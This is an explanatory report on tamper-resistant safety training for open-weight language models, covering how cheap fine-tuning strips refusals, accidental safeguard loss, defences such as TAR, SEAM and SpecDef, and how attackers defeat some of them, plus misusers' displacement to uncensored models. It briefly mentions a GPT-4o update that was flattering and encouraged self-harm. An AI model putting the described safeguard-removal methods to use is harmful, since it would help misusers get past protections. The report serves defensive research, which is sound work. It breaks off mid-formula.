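# Tamper-Resistant Safety Training and the Displacement of AI Misuse

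## What is tamper-resistant safety training, and what is displaced misuse?

Tamper-resistant safety training is a family of methods for making an AI model's refusals of dangerous requests hard to undo, even for someone who has a copy of the model. Displaced misuse occurs when someone stopped by these methods turns to another model, a different technique, or tools that don't involve AI. The methods are clearly useful to developers who release models for anyone to download, but whether they make the public safer also depends on displacement.

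### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus software to run it. The weights determine how the model turns a question into an answer, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the answers are good. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI with GPT-5, keeps the file on its own servers and lets people send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta with Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1, puts the file online, where anyone can download, run and change it. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" instead for most of them, since their developers keep the training code and data to themselves.

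Most of what a model knows comes from its first and longest round of training, on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round on a chosen set of examples, perhaps to teach the model to draft legal documents or handle a minority language. Safety training usually works the same way. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which adjusts its weights until it refuses such requests. Anyone with the file of weights can reverse this by fine-tuning the model again on examples of compliance.

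### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A company that runs a closed model can add other protections, such as filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for patterns of abuse and banning accounts. On a downloaded model, a filter is a separate program that the user can leave switched off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call this trivial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees, but still sees a use for such add-ons against accidents and unsophisticated users. Rules about who may have access don't work either, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, because nobody can control who gets the weights once they are public.

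The developer also can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters many casual misusers, but copies on private machines remain.

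That leaves only the safeguards the developer has built into the model's weights. These include safety training and data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A gap in the model's knowledge survives the download just as a habit of refusing does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is slightly too strong by its own account, since it also ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available.

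### What counts as tamper-resistant

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as changing a model's weights or its latent representations, the internal activity that carries a request through to an answer. Some tampering is accidental. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model on harmless data from its own business can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Malicious tampering is the kind that matters for misuse, and developers test their defences against it.

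Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) formally define tamper resistance in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A model with safeguard G is released with weights θ_G, which an attack changes to θ_G′. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model with weights θ_G′ still scores high on a safety test across a broad range of strong attacks. The defender also needs a good score for general ability, because replacing the weights with random noise would pass the safety test but make the model useless.

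A similar condition applies to the attacker. Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their main comparison, it may lose no more than 10% of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some attacks would count as successful even though they produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be of much help to a criminal. Even with the condition, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models they tested.

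The definition also limits the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. A limit is necessary because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues hope only to make the job "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, naturally measured by the circumvention cost, which is the money, time and skill a misuser needs to get the blocked ability back. This cost has a ceiling, because someone with a large share of the computing power that went into the original model can train a new one without safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues don't consider such attackers.

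### Who it is meant to stop

Releasing a model on the internet means giving it to everyone, "including terrorist groups and death cults", as Mazeika (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on the same work, put it. These people differ a great deal in what they can do with it. Tse and colleagues sort them into four tiers:

- Ordinary users, who never touch the weights and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and other ready-made tools.
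- Skilled developers, who have one machine and the public software for fine-tuning.
- Professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build other systems on top of it.
- Well-resourced actors, with money, data and expertise comparable to those of the company that made the model.

Curious users belong to the lowest tier. Ordinary safety training stops many of them because they have neither the skill nor much reason to remove it, so tamper resistance adds little protection against them.

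A criminal with little skill cannot fine-tune a model himself, and he may not get far even with one that complies. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), the security group Talos examined prompt logs from attackers' machines and found novices building malicious tools that technically worked but did little, and that they could hardly repair or improve. But a more capable person can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result, and the criminal then only has to find the download link. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. So tamper resistance protects against the unskilled criminal mostly indirectly, by making safeguards harder to remove for anyone who would otherwise publish a stripped copy. It has to deter every such person, because one public copy is enough.

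Funded groups are at the other end, and the richest of them fall outside the definition altogether. This is a concern because Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The training can most plausibly stop those in between, namely capable individuals and small teams on a limited budget.

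### Where misusers go instead

The word "displacement" comes from criminology. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* defines it as offenders responding to prevention efforts by changing the place, time, target or method of their crimes, or the type of crime they commit. Four kinds of displacement matter for AI models.

A misuser can move to another model. ReliaQuest's *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026) describes members of criminal forums complaining about the guardrails on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. The company, which sells security software, says criminals' preference has shifted towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which are weaker but more predictable. Talos saw one person switch from a censored model to an uncensored version, which completed the task without question. However,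 a specialist quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) thinks hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require technical skill and computing power. Forum posts and expert impressions can't establish how many people switch. For tamper resistance, the relevant switch is a smaller one, from a hardened open-weight model to an unhardened one that is about as good.

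He can also stay with the same model and change his method. Tamirisa and colleagues designed their defence to resist fine-tuning and did not address jailbreak prompts, so a person who fails to retrain the model might still jailbreak it. If data filtering kept the model from learning a dangerous fact, the user can look it up and paste it into the prompt, and Tse and colleagues warn that the model may then be able to use it.

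Someone whom a safeguard stops from misusing a model can also do without AI. For example, someone who wanted a model to write phishing emails can copy the wording of an old scam or pay another criminal to write them. This may take longer and work less well, in which case the safeguard has still achieved something.

Finally, a misuser who cannot strip the safety training from a current model can wait for somebody to post a stripped copy, or for another developer to release a comparable model without the hardening. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls waiting out a prevention measure a common form of displacement in time, especially when offenders know that the measure is temporary. The wait may be short, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

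Displacement is not inevitable. In 2008 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of crime-prevention projects and, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, observed displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers had looked for it. In 27%, they observed the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or ways that the project had not targeted. These projects changed physical and social settings, so the figures can't be used to forecast displacement in software, but the figures do rule out the assumption that every blocked misuser will go elsewhere.

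### A safeguard that holds and harm that falls

Researchers can attack a model in a laboratory to investigate whether its safeguard stays in place. But whether total harm falls depends on what people do and what else they could use, so a durable safeguard does not guarantee less harm.

A safeguard can protect the things it is fitted to without reducing overall harm, as car locks did in Britain. In 1970 Britain began to require steering-column locks in all new cars. New cars fell from 20.9% of the cars stolen in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without the locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* treats this as one of the few recorded cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, and adds that over a longer period the locks seem to have reduced theft for temporary use.

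The same applies to AI. Suppose a developer releases a hardened model and, after a year of trying, nobody has managed to remove its refusals. If everyone who would have removed them has downloaded an unhardened model of similar ability instead, the number of victims is the same even though the safeguard held. Conversely, a safeguard that an expert can remove in an afternoon might still lower total harm, as long as most would-be misusers are not experts and the expert doesn't share the modified model.

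Displacement depends a good deal on how close the substitute is. After West Germany began enforcing its helmet law in 1980, a thief riding a stolen motorcycle without a helmet was easy to spot, and motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 a year to about 50,000 by 1986. Over the same years, car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts ended slightly below where they had started. For the young men who stole motorcycles, a car was harder to take and a bicycle was much less fun, whereas an old car is nearly as useful to a car thief as a new one.

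Displacement can also be partial, and it can make matters worse. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one district and 50 of them reappear in the next, there are still 50 fewer crimes overall. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the one it replaced, and malign when offenders switch to more serious crimes. Judging whether a safety measure reduces harm therefore requires estimating how much damage misusers do after switching, as well as how many switch.

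People who argue over whether to release a model at all call this problem marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal where an open-weight model only repeats what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to safeguards, because hardening a model prevents very little if people can download an equivalent without the safeguard. This reasoning also lets every developer justify a release by pointing to the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

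Both questions came up in 2010, when the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, replaced it with an abuse-deterrent formulation, a pill that is hard to crush or dissolve and therefore hard to snort or inject. Misuse of OxyContin fell. But in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Researchers still disagree about how much of that rise the new pill caused.

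## How does fine-tuning undo safety training?

A model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it picks up most of its knowledge, will answer most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B (7B means seven billion weights), on 330 harmful requests. The pretrained versions gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests, respectively, compared with 0% and 2% for the safety-trained versions.

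According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained the model on safe answers to adversarial prompts, then trained it further using a second model that scored replies for safety. Meta also generated replies with a safety instruction in front of the request, and trained the model to reply that way without the instruction. But none of this removes knowledge from the model. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so safety training mostly changes whether the model uses that knowledge.

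### The first words of a reply

A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each choice depends on the request and on everything written so far. The probability of a complete harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful answer to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given x and the tokens before it. Safety training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only P(h₁ | x), the probability of the first token, so that the model almost never begins a harmful answer. The probability of continuing a harmful answer once it has begun can stay as high as before. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and they think the usual methods produce it.

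Their evidence is fairly direct. The safety-trained Llama 2 7B began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the researchers made the pretrained version, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of its answers that were harmful fell from 69% to 2%. They also compared the two versions' token-by-token predictions on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. Finally, when they started the safety-trained model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42% of the continuations were harmful.

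Safety training does little to teach the model anything beyond opening with a refusal. The example replies people write don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse. In the later stage, where the model's own replies are scored, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for how it would continue from one.

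Fine-tuning on harmful examples makes its largest adjustments to the same few opening tokens. It changes the weights to make the example answers more probable, and the loss at each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 contributes about 6.9. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability and the rest fairly normal probabilities, so the loss is largest at the opening. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22% after two steps, 76% after four and 88% after six.

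They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strongest over the first five tokens. The rate of harmful answers ended at about 5% instead of 89%. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't protect open-weight models, because whoever fine-tunes them would have to choose to apply the penalty.

Shallowness is probably only part of the explanation, though. The same researchers trained a version of Llama 2 7B to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. Writing in the first five tokens of a harmful answer then worked only 3% of the time, yet fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two other explanations from the literature, which could both be true alongside shallowness. One is that safety behaviour depends on a small fraction of the weights.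 The other is that fine-tuning lets a model slip back towards its pretrained state, because pretraining used so much more data than safety training did.

Standard safety training methods are still shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared one of them with a deeper method on three models. The deeper method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and the 100th token of a reply, where the effect of shallow training has typically faded.

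### The early studies

The fragility of safety training became widely known in October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service for less than $0.20. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2 7B, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50% and fifty raised it to 80%, while a hundred raised it no further. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the worst of five scores, so these figures are, if anything, conservative.

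In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, which showed that a much larger model was no safer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They used it to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at its release, on a single graphics processor (GPU). They spent less than $200 on the training examples and GPU rental. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the modified one refused 5. The modified model's scores on two tests of general ability did not fall.

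The following year, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and that of the 8B version in five minutes for under $0.50. These prices cover only GPU rental, so they are not directly comparable with Lermen and colleagues' $200, and they don't account for the skill required. The result is an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the same model can attach.

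### What newer models show

More recent models are not noticeably more resistant to fine-tuning. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft needed only one training example to remove the safety training of 15 models with 7 to 20 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from answering 13% of the requests on a test covering 44 categories of harm to answering 93%, and largely kept its general ability. On StrongREJECT, which also scores how specific and convincing the answers are, the same model rose from zero to only 46%, so its compliance had increased far more than its usefulness to a criminal.

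*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports similar damage from fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Gemma 2 2B then refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests on each of three tests, and refusals collapsed in the same way in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

These models are small by current standards, but the evidence suggests that larger models' refusals are, if anything, less robust. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) note their earlier finding that larger and more capable models can be even more vulnerable to some fine-tuning attacks. Large models are more expensive to fine-tune, which is a real obstacle, but the expense comes from the hardware rather than the safety training.

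Ordinary safety training is still useful. Microsoft (2026) stresses in its summary of the GRP-Obliteration work that this training meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

Customers can also fine-tune some closed models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to that copy without getting access to the weights. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Other researchers soon did the same to GPT-4, and *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports success rates of up to 95% with 340 examples.

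In principle, the company can screen the data customers upload. OpenAI's screening let through all of Qi and colleagues' harmful examples, but by the time of *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), it blocked openly harmful data for GPT-4. Screening for harmful examples still cannot catch an attack that uses only harmless ones. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on harmless data that passed the screening raised the average harmfulness of its answers from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale.

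In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that fine-tuning could still undo safety training in models from three companies. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning, and all three had harmfulness scores above 80% afterwards. The researchers thought the companies were making little effort to prevent this, since a simple filter on the model's replies would have stopped this attack. They knew of no method that would guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attack.

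Still, a company that runs the fine-tuning has options that it loses once the weights are public. It can filter replies, ban accounts, apply the penalty on changing the first few tokens, or add its own safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 23% of the time instead of 92%.

### Losing safeguards by accident

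The GPT-4 result with harmless data implies that honest users may weaken a model's refusals without wanting to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on ordinary examples of following instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 32% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% in Llama 2 7B. The effect was smaller than that of a deliberate attack, but it can be large. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that gave no harmful answers at first and gave them more than 52% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, even though the examples were chosen to conflict as little as possible with the safety training.

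The most thorough study so far is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, using only harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Ministral 8B, compliance rose from 24% to 92%. General instruction-following data caused most of the increases, while maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals intact. Chance also mattered, since runs with the same model and data differed by as much as 26 points.

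Cao and colleagues tested whether these models refused less because they could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to sort requests into harmful and harmless. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last point before the reply begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the other versions.

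So the distinction survives inside the model, but its connection to the reply weakens. This counts against Qi and colleagues' 2023 suggestion that the model loses its safety training altogether, and it fits the finding that safety training acts mainly on the opening words of the reply. However, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, a probe detects information in the model's internal activity that the model may not be using.

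Accidental loss of safety training can make misuse easier, as well as causing problems for the firms concerned. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own business and posts the result may be publishing a model with weak refusals, which a misuser can use without having to remove the safety training. Microsoft advises developers to repeat their safety tests whenever they fine-tune a model.

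### Willingness and ability

The fine-tuning described so far restores what might be called a model's willingness to answer. The model already had the knowledge, safety training made it refuse, and fine-tuning makes it answer again. The small number of examples is evidence of this. Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 requests in 11 categories of harm, and one example cannot contain the answers to requests in 44 categories, so the content must have come from pretraining.

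If the developer kept a subject out of the training data, the model has no knowledge of it for a few examples to bring out, so the misuser has to teach it the subject. He has to find a good deal of accurate technical material, be able to recognise that it is accurate, and do more training to teach it to the model. Casper and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples. The studies they cite include *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons.

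Filtering doesn't always work, though. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that its effects last when developers remove material on a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when they filter for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. This makes sense if a few examples can teach a tendency. Filtering for very narrow scientific topics has also failed, and so did one attempt with gpt-oss.

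Most of the percentages in these studies measure how often a model complies, not how good its answers are. Murphy and colleagues produced one version of a DeepSeek model that scored 93% for harmfulness, but found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality of its replies had dropped badly. Even without such damage, removing refusals gives the misuser only what the original model was able to do, so the same cheap attack becomes more dangerous with each more capable release.

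Developers can't always choose which kind of safeguard to rely on. Knowing how to attack a computer system overlaps heavily with knowing how to defend one, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit the harmful skill without also limiting the useful one. For now, a developer who wants an open-weight model to be good at computer security has to leave in much of the ability to attack systems and rely on refusals.

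## How does tamper-resistant training try to prevent removal?

Ordinary safety training targets a model's behaviour on the day of release. Tamper-resistant training also targets its behaviour after a stranger has fine-tuned it.

Each step of fine-tuning relies on the gradient, which records how the loss on a few examples would change if each weight went up slightly. The software moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

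θ_new = θ − η × g

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate. The attacker chooses the examples, the step size and the number of steps, while the defender chooses only the starting value of θ. Several methods therefore search for starting weights that make harmful fine-tuning work poorly. Data filtering instead tries to ensure that the model has no dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back.

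### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It builds simulated attacks into the training itself, as follows:

1. Give the model an initial safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers trained the model until its internal activity on hazardous text resembled random noise.
2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
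3. At several points along this attack, measure how much of the blocked ability the copy has recovered.
4. Work out which change to the weights would have reduced that recovery, and apply the change to the original rather than the copy. At the same time, correct for any loss of ordinary ability.
5. Discard the copy and start again from step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

The initial safeguard hides the knowledge, and the rehearsals make the safeguard last. Without the rehearsals, the safeguard cut the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back to 61.6% on average.

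Step 4 uses a shortcut because calculating exactly how a change to the starting weights would alter the result of a 64-step attack takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. The researchers instead treat the attack as adding a fixed shift to the weights, so a change that helps at the end of the attack should also help at the beginning. The shortcut comes from meta-learning, which usually aims to produce a model that learns new tasks quickly, whereas TAR aims to produce one that learns a particular subject slowly.

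In symbols, TAR searches for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first half deals with the attack. D_TR is a set of texts on the dangerous subject, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe. E is the average over the attacks in the rehearsal set. The second half protects ordinary ability, which the researchers measure on D_retain, a set of harmless texts. The two λs set how much each half counts, and in the biosecurity experiments λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

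The retain term has two parts of its own:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θG₀(x)‖² ]

Here x is a harmless text and L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting its next token. h_θ(x) is the model's internal activity while it processes x, and h_θG₀(x) is the same activity in the model as it was after step 1. The double bars denote the distance between the two. The term penalises the model for predicting harmless text badly and for processing it differently than it did after step 1.

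The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. One option is the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, so that the defender gains whenever the attacker does badly. With that choice, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding high entropy, which kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. In one later test, the model's predictions on biosecurity text stayed close to random guessing for about 200 steps, three times the length of any simulated attack used in training.

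The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions about three hazardous fields. The researchers ran 26 different attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 on each of the others, and most attacks lasted 500 steps. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly, except in the last column, which gives percentage points lost on a broad test of general knowledge.

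| Field | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best of four rival defences after attack | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 12.6 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 7.5 |

These are large gains over the rival methods, but the average loss of 10.6 points in general knowledge is a serious drawback for a developer whose model has to compete with unhardened ones. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 let the biosecurity model keep almost eight more points of general knowledge, but its accuracy after attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

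The averages also include some attacks that worked. TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some step sizes unlike those in the rehearsals. An earlier version failed when an attacker fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on biosecurity text, and accuracy recovered to 58.7%. When the researchers added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, the figure dropped to 29.7%. A developer can therefore patch a known weakness, but TAR works best against attacks included in the rehearsals, and attackers can try others after release.

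TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. For these, the researchers replaced entropy with a loss that favors refusals over harmful answers after an attack. After five fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful test prompts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3 8B. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

The paper originally reported robustness at 1,000 steps. Outside researchers then got different results by shuffling the attack data differently, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that a bug had caused their tests to reuse shuffling orders from training. With the bug fixed, the protection was consistent up to 500 steps and variable after that.

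### Why counting steps can mislead

The number of steps is an unreliable measure of the attacker's effort because it depends on a setting that the attacker controls.

Suppose the whole attack comes down to adjusting a single weight, and let e be its remaining distance from the value the attacker wants. Let the loss be ½ae², where a is the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends upwards away from its lowest point. The gradient is then ae, and one step of fine-tuning gives

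e_new = e − ηae = (1 − ηa) × e

Each step multiplies the error by (1 − ηa), so (1 − ηa)ⁿ of it remains after n steps. The attacker needs n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − ηa) steps to reduce the error to 1% of its starting value.

| Invented case | Curvature a | Step size η | Error left after each step | Steps to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.1 | 90% | about 44 |
| Defender flattens the loss | 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.9% | about 4,600 |
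| Attacker enlarges the steps | 0.01 | 10 | 90% | about 44 |

The defender makes the attack a hundred times longer, but the attacker can undo this by changing one setting, the learning rate η. A developer who tested only at η = 0.1 would miss this and report resistance to thousands of steps.

A real model has billions of weights and a different curvature in each direction, which gives the defender another option. If the example had a second weight with a curvature of 1,000, any step size above 0.002 would overshoot so badly in that direction that the error would grow with every step. The attacker could no longer speed up training by taking larger steps. At a workable step size, such as η = 0.001, the first weight, with its original curvature of 1, would again need about 4,600 steps.

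*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a defence called SpecDef. It multiplies the largest components of a few of the model's weight matrices by a factor such as 10,000 and inserts a layer next to each matrix to cancel the effect. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss becomes extremely steep in some directions. The procedure takes under 15 seconds for a 20-billion-weight model. With a large enough factor, fine-tuning broke down at every step size the researchers tried, and more sophisticated training algorithms did not overcome the defence.

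Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can defeat it. The attacker replaces each layer with k layers that together are equivalent to it, which reduces the largest factor M to its k-th root. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the factor falls to 10, and ordinary step sizes work again. Training the larger model takes more compute, but only in proportion to its size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, and they add that defences which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat.

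The toy example shows that a claim of resistance to a given number of steps means little unless the testers searched for the step size that best suits the attacker. It doesn't prove that TAR fails, since Tamirisa and colleagues did vary the step size in their attacks. But when Rosati and colleagues retested the earlier defences with varied step sizes, all of them failed, including TAR.

### SEAM: making the attack damage the model

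When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model usually lost much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues considered this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) makes this loss of ability the goal of its method, SEAM. The method tries to leave the attacker with a model too damaged to be useful, rather than to slow the attacker down.

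SEAM compares two gradients. One, g_a, comes from harmful questions with harmful answers, and its negative is the direction in which an attacker would move the weights. The other, g_b, comes from ordinary questions and answers. The self-destructive loss is the cosine similarity between them:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖)

This is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Training pushes it towards −1. To see what this achieves, consider an attacker who takes one small step, changing the weights by −η × g_a. The loss on ordinary questions then changes by approximately

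−η × (g_a · g_b)

If the gradients are opposed, g_a · g_b is negative and the whole expression is positive, so training the model to answer harmful questions makes it worse at ordinary ones. A larger step size does more damage. This is an advantage over a defence based on flattening, which an attacker can counter by increasing the step size.

The complete objective adds two more terms:

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd

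L_ul, the unlearning term, makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so the attacker needs more steps and the damage has more time to build up. L_up trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts and keeps it stable. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. Without L_up, the model scored close to chance on general tests. Without L_sd, it kept its general ability even under strong attacks, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the self-destruction.

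Minimising L_sd exactly would require knowing how every weight's gradient depends on every other weight. For a model with seven billion weights, this would take a table with about 49 billion billion entries. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the information they need by changing the weights very slightly and measuring how the two gradients change.

The researchers tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2 7B. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. The standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. Weak versions of the attack left the model largely harmless, while the strongest version pushed its general score below 30%, which is near guessing on some of the tests. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score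 rose above 10% while its general score stayed above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison met this standard. In a separate test, they attacked the model with categories of harm that SEAM had not trained on. The gentlest of these attacks produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which would narrowly count as a success, although the undefended model scored 27.1% for harmfulness.

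An attacker might try to protect the model's general ability by mixing ordinary examples into the harmful ones. When Wang and colleagues tested this with 20% harmful data, the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 76.6% and the SEAM model only 9.5%. However, the SEAM model's general score remained at 50.8%, so the attack had not triggered the trap, and something else, perhaps the unlearning term, must have kept the answers harmless. The researchers leave open whether an attack designed to learn one particular harmful task while preserving general ability would succeed, and they haven't tested SEAM on very large models.

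### Representation noising

TAR's initial safeguard replaces the internal activity that hazardous text produces with noise. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, built a whole defence on a similar idea. Since ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place, they tried to remove the internal representations that carry it. Their method minimises

ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

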